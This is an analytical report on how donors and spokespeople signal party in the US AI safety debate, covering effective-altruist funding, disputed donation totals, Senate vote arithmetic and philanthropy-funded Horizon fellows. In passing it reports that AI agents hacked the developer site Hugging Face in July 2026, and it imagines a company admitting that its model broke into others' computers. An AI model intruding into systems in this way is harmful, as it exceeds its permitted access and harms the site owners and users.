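# Donors and Messengers as Partisan Signals in the US Debate over AI Safety

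## How funders and spokespeople signal a party

In US politics, AI safety is the effort to have government guard against serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its supporters include researchers, charities, members of both parties and one of the leading AI companies, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Much of its money and staff come from the effective altruism movement and from donors who lean Democratic. Opponents of AI regulation have used these ties, along with Anthropic's commercial interests, to present AI safety as one party's project or a business strategy.

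A *source cue* is information about who backs or opposes a policy. Few people will read a bill on AI model testing, so most judge it partly by who supports or opposes it. The cue may come from the *messenger*, the person or group who delivers a message, or from the funder, who is often someone else. For example, a retired general may appear in an advertisement that a software billionaire paid for. *Funder disclosure* means telling an audience who paid for a message or an organisation. A *partisan frame* presents an issue as the project of one party and its allies. "Democratic billionaires are behind this bill" is a partisan frame because it ties the bill to a party instead of making a claim about what the bill would do, such as delay new models by six months.

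### The policies and the people who pay

Safety advocates' proposals range from reporting duties to a complete halt. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert, told Newsweek that both parties appear to support safety requirements, possibly including independent tests and company reports on safety procedures and incidents (*AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, plans to push for outside experts to evaluate leading models against safety standards, and for a law clarifying that companies can be held responsible when their systems act harmfully, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). A Senate draft from September 2026 went further, combining a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable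 steps against harm, with federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities. Many who favour testing want neither a pause nor a ban. Representative George Whitesides, a Democrat who is launching a House caucus on AI safety with one fellow Democrat and one Republican, calls the choice between doing nothing and banning AI a false one.

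Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and tries to act on them. It goes back to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, the name came in 2012, when members of that group and of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours set up the Centre for Effective Altruism. Followers look for problems that are large, solvable and neglected. This led some to malaria nets, which can save a child's life for about $5,500 on average, and others to pandemics, factory farming and the problem of keeping very capable AI systems under human control. *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, counts tens of thousands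 of participants in more than 70 countries. It describes Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, as a foundation inspired by effective altruism. Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which about 70% of members of the effective altruism (EA) movement leaned left. The figure needs some care, because EA has no membership roll from which to draw a proper sample, and leaning left is not the same as giving money to Democrats. Still, the lean is no secret, and people can publicise it without making anything up.

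The two channels for American political money that matter most here are super PACs and 501(c)(4) nonprofits. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it works independently of the candidates. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission, which publishes their names. A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, may lobby freely and do some election work, so long as that is not its main activity. It does not have to name its donors publicly. If it gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing lists the nonprofit as the donor, and the original donors may remain unknown. Opponents of a super PAC can cite the names, dates and amounts in its filings, which reporters can check against other donations. When a 501(c)(4) does not disclose its donors, critics can suspect them of favouring a party whether or not they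 do.

### Why both parties' votes matter

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, so it might seem that a Democratic label would now do an AI bill no harm. Senate rules make that wrong. Most bills can pass by a simple majority once they reach a final vote, but ending debate takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can block a bill. This is the filibuster, and Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*, expects it to survive at least until the 2028 election. Democrats will have 56 seats. They need four Republicans to get past a filibuster, and then they face President Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and holds the veto until January 2029. If every member votes, an override takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, which works out at 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House, by the count in Stevenson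 (2026), *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

Either party can block a bill. In September 2026, Senate Democrats, still in the minority, stopped a Republican bill on the energy costs of data centres because they thought it was too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* (2026).

Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws, raises the stakes further. With Congress slow to act, the states have written their own AI rules. In 2025, technology companies and their allies tried to block state rules without proposing federal ones to replace them. They put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a budget reconciliation bill, a type of tax and spending bill that needs only a simple Senate majority, and tied the ban to federal broadband money, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky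 Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The Republican-led Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, although White House technology advisers supported it and Microsoft and Meta had made it a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, had apparently failed by that December, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported.

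Later drafts offered some federal safety duties in exchange for limits on the states. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed three years of preemption in June 2026, and a safety group objected that their plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The September draft in the Senate would also have overridden state AI laws. Such a trade needs people on both sides who can make it publicly without serious political harm. A partisan frame can stop it just by embarrassing the handful of Republican senators whose votes would pass it, even if the country doesn't turn against AI safety.

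### From a donor's name to a lost vote

The process by which a funder or a speaker costs a policy support has four steps.

1. A donor or messenger has a party leaning that outsiders can discover, from donation records, past jobs or public statements.
2. Opponents publicise the leaning and attach it to the policy.
3. The audience infers whose side the policy is on.
4. Support shifts. People who identify with the other party cool towards the policy, and people in the donor's own party may warm to it.

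A donor does not always signal a party to voters. One who gives to both parties is hard to portray as partisan, and a true story about a donor who favors one party won't influence voters if nobody outside Washington hears it. Voters may also draw no conclusion from a grantmaker's name if they don't recognize it, or if they have a clearer cue, such as a Republican co-sponsor. For a Republican voter, Obernolte's name on a draft probably counts for more than the name of a foundation that once paid for research on the subject.

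The last step is easy to misread in a poll that reports only overall support. Suppose that 70% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans favour mandatory testing, and that a story about the donors moves those figures to 74% and 62%. If the parties are equal in size, average support falls only from 70% to 68%, but the party gap (the difference between Democratic and Republican support) grows from zero to 12 percentage points. That gap matters more to a senator from a Republican state than the small drop in the average. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can provide real ones.

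Legislators and voters may also respond quite differently to the same cue. Legislators and their staff meet the advocacy groups, read the trade press and often know who funds whom, so they may already know a name that is new to the public. They also have more to lose, since their votes are public and a primary opponent can use those votes against them. Some already judge a policy by who funds its supporters. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late 2026 that he would press for strong AI guardrails, the outgoing Republican representative Thomas Massie answered that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and set up PACs to fund politicians. Massie was objecting to corporate influence rather than to Democrats, so a source cue can signal a financial interest as well as a party.

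Ordinary voters mostly lack this knowledge, and there is some reason to doubt that they picked it up in the autumn of 2026. Administration officials were attacking effective altruism by name in September, yet Forlini reported that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since their campaign began, and cited a *Politico* poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. In Congress, by contrast, AI safety talks between Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Days later, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Democratic Senator Mark Warner, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

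The evidence is too thin to conclude that the attacks moved legislators but not voters. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had issued loud warnings of their own that month, which could have raised public concern whatever officials posted. Cruz attributed the delay to a lack of bipartisan agreement on the bill, which might mean a dispute over preemption or liability rather than donors. The episode does show that public worry and Senate votes can diverge, so one is a poor measure of the other.

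### Four claims that critics run together

Critics of AI safety funding often make four claims together, though each needs its own evidence: that the money leans to one party, that the groups are coordinated, that the motive is commercial, and that the policy is wrong. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, combined most of these claims when he wrote of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" ("doomer" is a hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause human extinction).

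Public records show whether the money leans to one party, at least where the law requires disclosure. Coordination between groups is harder to show. Two groups with the same funder may never have spoken to each other, and a critic who alleges a joint campaign should be able to point to shared plans, shared drafts or instructions from the funder.

Commercial motive is even harder to judge, because it concerns what people want. In October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm shapes rules to serve itself and burden its rivals. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, the columnist Reed Albergotti (2025) thought Clark and Amodei sincere. He also included the view of the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees are truly worried but argued that the company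 still benefits from framing safety as a problem. That seems logically right, since a firm can profit from a fear that its staff honestly hold. Suspicion of motive also comes from the left. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-wing *American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that the real reason for a slowdown could be the finances of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are rapidly spending investors' money.

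Who backs a policy, and why, does not settle whether it is any good. Trahan's plan would have outside experts test leading models. Even if every dollar behind it came from Democrats, its supporters planned their campaign together, and one AI company backs it because the cost would hurt smaller rivals, the plan could still catch a dangerous model before release, or it could produce only paperwork. Judging it requires knowing whether the tests detect the dangers, how often they hold up harmless models, and how much harm the delays do. On the other side of the debate, Meta's interest in the 2025 ban on state laws likewise does not show that fifty sets of rules would work better than one.

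A source's interest is fair evidence about its reliability when the audience has to take the source's word for something. If an AI company announces that its unreleased model is dangerously good at hacking, outsiders may have no way to check, so it matters that the company might gain from the alarm. A listener can weigh the statement by dividing the probability that the company would make it if it were true by the probability that the company would make it if it were false. Multiplying her prior odds by this ratio gives her odds after hearing the statement. If the company is equally likely to sound the alarm in either case, the ratio is one and her odds should not change. People therefore make a mistake when they treat a self-interested warning as proof that nothing is wrong.

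Claims from an interested source need less discounting when they are easier to check. Once outsiders can rerun a test or read the full argument, they can judge the work directly, although an interested funder may still have chosen which tests to run and which results to publish. Claims that go against the source's own interest deserve extra belief, so a company's admission that its own model broke into someone else's computers is more credible than its warning about a competitor's model.

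## The party giving of effective-altruist donors

In November 2025 the White House adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, argued on X that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of think tanks and nonprofits, which he said effective altruist billionaires had funded with $1 billion. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks was drawing on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn of AI catastrophe and their funders.

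As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. This is weak evidence, because the two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend there. Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a well-known newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. His point was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because many more Americans now tell pollsters they fear extinction. But by the time more Americans said so, the heads of the AI companies were also warning of extinction.

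In her December 2023 Techdirt article *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Weiss-Blatt put effective altruist funding of work on existential risk from AI at half a billion dollars since 2014. She later wrote on X that two summaries of the public data, with totals of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Adding that money brought her total to "over $1 Billion".

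In the smaller of the two summaries, one institute's money makes up more than half of the total. Most of it came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 by Vitalik Buterin, the Canadian who created Ethereum. A gift to an institute is not spending on a publicity campaign, and much of the money may go unspent for years. Buterin also doesn't fit an account of these donors as Democratic funders, because federal law bars foreigners without permanent residence from giving to American candidates, parties or super PACs. The same bar applies to Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian Skype engineer whom Weiss-Blatt also lists among the main donors.

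According to Roytburg, Coefficient Giving, which most coverage still called Open Philanthropy, was the largest donor by far. A spokesperson told her that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. That describes its grants but not the election donations of the man who supplies most of its money. Critics have those donations in mind when they call the funding Democratic.

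### Grants, transfers and forecasts

Weiss-Blatt's total has since grown to $2.879 billion in *Nearly $3 Billion* (October 2026). About 71% of this, or roughly $2 billion, is Coefficient Giving's. The total combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving, each of which supports a different conclusion.

Past grants, the firmest of the three, show how large a field is and how far it depends on one funder. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Recent examples include $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, more than $70 million over two years for the technical lab Redwood Research, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks how fast AI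 is improving. None of this money is for a political party, though a critic could fairly say that labs with so much money from one source will hesitate to contradict it. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, OpenAI itself turned to Redwood for help when AI agents hacked the developer site Hugging Face in July 2026.

Transfers show who directs money through whom, but they are easy to count twice. If a foundation gives $10 million to a fund that passes it all to a university, a map that adds both transfers shows $20 million, although the university received only $10 million.

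Projections are the least reliable figures. Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, including $352 million it committed in August alone. The full sum would be more than a third of Weiss-Blatt's total, if the total includes all of it. But a very large forecast in this field has failed before. In May 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and one of effective altruism's biggest benefactors, predicted that he would spend "north of $100 million" on the 2024 elections, with a soft ceiling of $1 billion. FTX had collapsed by that November, and almost none of the spending he predicted took place.

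### The $611 million

The Bull Moose Project, a populist conservative policy group, says much more directly that effective altruist donors favor Democrats. Its report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, came out in late April 2026, according to the group's *Quarterly Update, Q2 2026*. The report describes a network of effective altruist "megadonors" and people connected to Anthropic, including its co-founders, board members, investors and employees. Bull Moose calculates that this network has spent $5.9 billion and publicly committed another $37.8 billion. It puts the network's political giving at more than $611 million, with 99.8% going to Democrats.

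Donors had not yet given about 86% of the headline figure. Much of that money depends on a promise by Anthropic's seven co-founders to give away 80% of their equity. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* treats the promise as a prospect for charities. The political giving equals about a tenth of the money already spent. Yet Buzzetti, the Bull Moose Project's president, said in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* that the groups had spent $6 billion "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes".

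That description is badly wrong about Coefficient Giving, whose $3.9 billion in grants is about two thirds of the money spent. Much of the group's giving goes to global health. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) sets out plans to give $4.5 billion between 2026 and 2028 to programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, including at least $2 billion for malaria. Bull Moose has a better case with the fellowships that place AI specialists in government offices, since those grants do reach people who write policy.

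Dustin Moskovitz accounts for $135 million of the $611 million, or 22%. The other $476 million must have come from other donors. Bull Moose's summary names Reid Hoffman, Reed Hastings and Bankman-Fried, but gives no figure for any of them. It is also unclear what the 99.8% is a percentage of, because three sources describe it differently and are unlikely all to be right. In the summary, it is the Democratic share of all the network's political giving. Buzzetti's press release applies it only to donations from Anthropic's founders, board and employees. The *New York Post*, in a passage that the technology blog Pixel Envy quotes in *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, described the $611 million as including gifts to dark-money groups and AI safety nonprofits, and applied the percentage only to candidates.

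### Moskovitz's record

Other sources support Bull Moose's figure for Moskovitz himself. He and Tuna gave $35 million to Hillary Clinton and other Democrats in 2016, according to Solomon's *Facebook Co-Founder Dustin Moskovitz Gives $35M to Hillary Clinton and Demcrats*. He spent more than $50 million to elect Joe Biden in 2020. For 2024, the research group OpenSecrets, which compiles Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, credits him with $50.7 million, as listed in Newser's *The Top 10 Donors in the 2024 Election*. The three years total about $136 million.

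His donations strongly suggest that he is a Democrat. The largest listed under his name in LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people, is $46.9 million to Future Forward, which FactCheck.org's *Future Forward USA PAC (FF PAC)* (2022) describes as a liberal committee created to support Biden's election. Another $3.5 million went to Senate Majority PAC, which works to elect Democratic senators. Bull Moose found no gift to a Republican. FEC totals are a lower bound because they omit money given through companies and nonprofits that need not name donors, as Brice and Rapp (2024) note in *Where Silicon Valley is spending its millions in political donations, charted*.

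Nothing in the records links these gifts to AI. Moskovitz and Tuna pledged the first $20 million in September 2016, including $5 million for an environmental group's election fund and $5 million for a committee that the climate campaigner Tom Steyer had formed with labour unions, Fortune (2016) reported. They said they wanted to support Clinton as well as oppose Trump, and spoke of tolerance, diversity and interdependence. Moskovitz also wrote that they had reservations about anyone using large sums to influence elections. Party insiders guessed at the time that Trump was his whole reason for giving, and would not have been surprised if he stopped after a Trump loss. The later record fits that guess fairly well, since nearly all of the $135 million was given in the three years when Trump was on the ballot.

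This should matter to anyone asking whether he funds AI safety to help Democrats. It probably does little to help him with the Trump administration, which has no reason to prefer a donor who opposes the president personally to one who merely likes the other party.

Bull Moose calls the network one of the most concentrated political and philanthropic machines in modern American history. Elon Musk made $291.5 million in political donations in 2024 alone, more than twice what Moskovitz had given in all and almost half of the whole $611 million. Only two of that year's ten largest donors were Democrats, Moskovitz and Michael Bloomberg. Republican-leaning donors again dominated the top of the list in the 2026 midterms, according to a New York Times analysis reprinted in RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026).

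### The FTX money

Bankman-Fried was the Democrats' second-largest individual donor in the 2021–22 election cycle, giving $39.8 million, according to OpenSecrets figures that Fortune (2022) published the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In the best-known race he funded, a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon, a committee he had set up spent $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, and MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reports that one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Flynn lost the primary. If the money hurt him with Democratic voters, it did so by marking him as an outsider's candidate, even though it came from a major donor to their own party.

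Other FTX executives also gave heavily, and one of them, Ryan Salame, gave mainly to Republicans. Salame, who ran an FTX subsidiary, donated nearly $23 million, almost all of it to Republicans, according to FEC data in Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news site. OpenSecrets put his Republican giving closer to $20 million. The Daily Wire traced $12 million of it to American Dream Federal Action, which backed Republican Senate candidates in North Carolina and Alabama, and another $4.5 million to the main Republican super PACs for the House and the Senate. Across the company, disclosed gifts came to at least $44.6 million for liberal candidates and causes, about 65% of the total, and at least $23.9 million for Republicans, according to Roll Call's *FTX leaders' political donations topped $1M weeks before bankruptcy* (2023).

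Bull Moose's total cannot include all of these gifts. If 99.8% of the $611 million went to Democrats, only about $1.2 million went to everyone else, and FTX's gifts to Republicans were about twenty times that. If Bull Moose had counted them, the Democratic share would have been about 96%. The Democratic share of just Moskovitz's $135 million and all the disclosed FTX money is about 88%.

Bankman-Fried may have given more to Republicans than the records show. He has admitted keeping significant donations to them out of public view, according to Blockworks' *Not Just Democrats*. He is a convicted fraudster, so his word is poor evidence for any particular amount, and nobody has published a reliable one. Still, his admission means the 88% figure could be too high.

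It is reasonable to leave Salame out because he was not known for any commitment to effective altruism, while Bankman-Fried often spoke of his. But if donors are classified by their beliefs, the same test has to apply to Democratic donors.

Reid Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and was a founding investor in OpenAI, Anthropic's chief rival, and he has written at length in favour of building AI quickly. Brice and Rapp found that he and Dustin Moskovitz had each given Democrats more than $55 million over four years, more than anyone else in their survey of Silicon Valley. The Washington Examiner reported that Hoffman gave $10 million to Future Forward in 2024. Moskovitz has also funded that committee, which shows that both men wanted a Democratic president.

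Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined Anthropic's board in May 2025. He had been a large Democratic donor for years before that, and joining the board does not make his earlier gifts AI safety money. If the total instead covers donors connected to the company, Hastings belongs in it. Salame arguably does too, because FTX was an early investor in Anthropic and Bull Moose includes investors. Either rule is defensible, but counting Hastings by connection while leaving out Salame mixes the two and raises the Democratic share.

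If effective-altruist donors are those who believe in effective altruism, the two large ones with public donation totals are Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Together they gave about $175 million, or 29% of the total Bull Moose counts. Smaller effective-altruist donors would add to this, but nothing suggests that they would add hundreds of millions.

Ties to FTX became a liability as soon as it failed. Within days politicians were giving its money to charity, including Representative Chuy Garcia of Illinois, who gave $2,900 to a group that teaches financial literacy, according to another Fortune report (2022). Critics still invoke Bankman-Fried more than three years after the collapse, and he features in both Sacks's argument and Bull Moose's summary.

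### Members and staff

The movement's members lean the same way as its donors, though less strongly than a figure of 99.8% would suggest. The 2024 survey found about 70% of effective altruists on the left, and the other 30% are not necessarily Republicans. Forlini reported that 68.8% of those surveyed were men, 75% were white and the average age was 32.4. Some members favour open borders or think gender is a social construct, and hostile social media accounts have used both views against the movement. The survey counts a student who gives $50 the same as Moskovitz, so it describes the movement's culture but provides little evidence about its money.

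Staff donations in 2026 went mainly to Democrats, though for a reason related to AI. Employees of Coefficient Giving, Redwood Research, 80,000 Hours and other organisations gave directly to Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, which carries a disclosure about Coefficient Giving. The same two candidates received the most from Anthropic's employees. Both were Democratic state legislators running for Congress, and each had led his state's best-known AI safety bill, Bores in New York and Wiener in California. A donor who cared only about AI safety might well have picked them, but an opponent reading the filings will still see donations to Democrats.

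Some money has also gone to the Republican side. Defending Our Values PAC, which supports Republicans who favour AI safeguards, reported gifts of between $1,000 and $100,000 from a few employees of Anthropic and the software company Adobe, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The PAC belongs to the Public First network, which also has a Democratic arm and takes money from Anthropic. These sums hardly change the overall balance, but they mean that "zero to Republicans" is untrue of the wider field, even if it is true of Moskovitz.

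### Who pays the critics

Less is public about who funds the Bull Moose Project. Pixel Envy reports that the group shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees and to which Trump gave $1 million. This party tie is much like the ones Bull Moose looks for in others. It doesn't refute the group's arithmetic, which still has to be checked, just as Moskovitz's giving doesn't refute the case for testing AI models.

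The *New York Post*'s coverage of the report quoted Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, on the dangers of "doomerism". Pixel Envy complained that the newspaper didn't say who funds his group. Build American AI is part of Leading the Future, the super PAC network that wants light national rules for AI. The network's backers include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, was the tenth-largest donor of 2024, one place below Moskovitz, and Brice and Rapp found that his giving leaned Republican.

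The press reported that Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, but its FEC report shows that the super PAC had received $50.3 million by the end of that year. Pledges and money for its nonprofit arm may explain the difference.

Sacks also started his own AI super PAC after leaving his White House post, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newspaper asked Coefficient Giving and Tallinn to comment on their part in AI safety, but Coefficient declined and Tallinn did not reply. AI companies and a handful of their executives and investors had put more than $180 million into super PACs and dark-money groups by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). That figure includes both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is not a measure of money spent against regulation.

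## Philanthropy-funded policy fellows in Washington

A policy fellow works full-time in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, and an outside organisation pays their salary. The best-known scheme for AI specialists is the Horizon Fellowship, run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit. It has more than 100 current and former fellows.

### From a grant to a desk in the Senate

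The fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which provided almost $3 million for the first group of fellows in 2022. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran the project. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had no experience running a nonprofit, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the fellowship until he could set up a separate organisation. His co-founder, Joan Gass, had been a managing director at the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to The Org's *Joan Gass*. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

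Horizon has since become much richer. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, and total assets of $20 million in 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million in 2023, 39% of the three-year total. Horizon says its many donors span the ideological spectrum, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (second half of 2025). The filings aren't enough to confirm this, because another $10.9 million came in 2024 through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which manage donor-advised funds. Donors recommend the grants from these funds, but the filings list the managing charity as the giver. The money could have come from Moskovitz,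 a Republican, or someone with no interest in either party. Horizon says it takes no money from companies or governments, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026).

Applicants need no policy experience. They answer written questions, have interviews and do a short paid work test. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) describes the schedule for the 2027 fellows. From January to March they train part-time and remotely, learning how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo, and then meet in Washington for a weekend. In April and May they look for a host. Each fellow decides which offices to approach, while Horizon makes introductions and helps with applications and interviews. Most receive several offers. Once the placement starts, Horizon pays the salary and the host directs the work.

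Most fellows earn a base salary of $130,000, and senior fellows earn at least $190,000. Junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks, earn $78,000. In 2023, when most fellows earned $105,000, Zwetsloot said he didn't want to pay so much that he attracted people who would never accept a government salary afterwards. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

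Fellows appeal to their hosts because they are specialists whom the hosts don't have to pay. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity recommendation for donors, says that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs enter government. It also quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI.

### Whose conflict of interest counts

The Examiner cites the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 as the law that lets a nonprofit pay someone who works in Congress or the administration. Congress wrote the act mainly for staff exchanges between federal agencies and outside bodies, and each chamber also has its own ethics rules. The Senate requires outsiders who work full-time in its offices for more than 90 days a year to agree in writing to follow its code of conduct. Under House guidance, offices should not give fellows duties that would benefit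 the sponsoring organisation, apart from what the fellows learn.

It isn't clear how the House guidance applies here. The sponsor, Horizon, says it takes no policy positions and so has little to gain from any particular bill. The foundation that launched Horizon has strong views about AI, but a rule about sponsors doesn't clearly cover their donors.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service refuses money for its fellowship from anyone who appears to want specific policy outcomes. This rule would exclude a donor who wanted a fellow to write a particular licensing bill, but not one who expected more AI specialists in government to bring more attention to AI risk, which is probably the more realistic case. Horizon also makes separate career grants, but not for jobs at 501(c)(4) nonprofits, lobbying or campaign work.

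Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has proposed a stricter rule that would keep fellows away from any subject in which their funder has a policy interest. For Horizon, this would be close to a ban, because its fellows' expertise is mostly in AI and biotechnology, the fields its first funder cares about. Disclosure would be less restrictive. Host offices know that Horizon pays the fellow, and Horizon posts fellows' biographies on its website, but it is unclear how much the offices learn about who funds Horizon.

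### What Politico found in 2023

The public argument started with Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico in October 2023. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation. Bordelon showed that each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who wanted the government to license advanced AI developers, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other current or former fellows worked at the House Science and Senate Commerce committees and in the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State. Photographs showed at least two fellows inside a closed Senate forum where technology executives met senators.

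Bordelon also reported the funder's ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and one of Open Philanthropy's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board. Stretton concluded that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes too far, because a foundation was paying the staffers, not an AI company, and Moskovitz had promised to give any return on his Anthropic shares to philanthropy. The worry about Blumenthal's office was more reasonable, because someone who has just left OpenAI has a possible conflict of interest when he works on licences for OpenAI, whoever pays his salary.

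More broadly, Bordelon suggested that the fellows were turning Congress towards the risk of human extinction and away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, but he had less evidence for this. His best evidence was an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks". The same document said that candidates need not hold any particular worldview, and the line about shared interests no longer appeared on Horizon's page about the programme. That line still matters because a funder that recruits people who already agree with it doesn't need to instruct them.

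Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't steer fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active part in screening, training or placing fellows, even while it housed the program.

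The host offices mostly played down their fellows' work. Heinrich's office said that senior aides supervised his fellow, and Young's said that his had little to do with AI policy. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow, whom the committee had since hired, worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research. Rounds's office did not respond, and Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

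Politico's later article *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that more than half a dozen sceptical AI and biosecurity researchers thought the network of funded staff was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. These researchers knew the field well, but they were also competing for the same lawmakers' attention, so their view warrants some of the same caution as Horizon's.

Partisanship played little part in the debate at this stage. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, one of the network's main critics in Bordelon's reporting, had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. David Skaggs, who wanted full disclosure of the fellows' backing, was a former Democratic congressman. Lazzaro (2023) retold the story in Fortune's AI newsletter and stressed the ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet, reported the same facts but opened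 by calling the funder's backing "left-wing", a partisan label Bordelon had not used.

### What is unusual about Horizon

Outside money has paid for congressional fellows since long before AI became a concern. The American Political Science Association started its programme in 1953 and still promises an inside view of Congress in its *Fellowship FAQs*. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to Congress since 1973. New programmes keep appearing in other fields. *With Honor Institute Congressional Fellowship 2027* (Isaac O, 2026) advertises a paid 13-month placement in Congress from another nonprofit.

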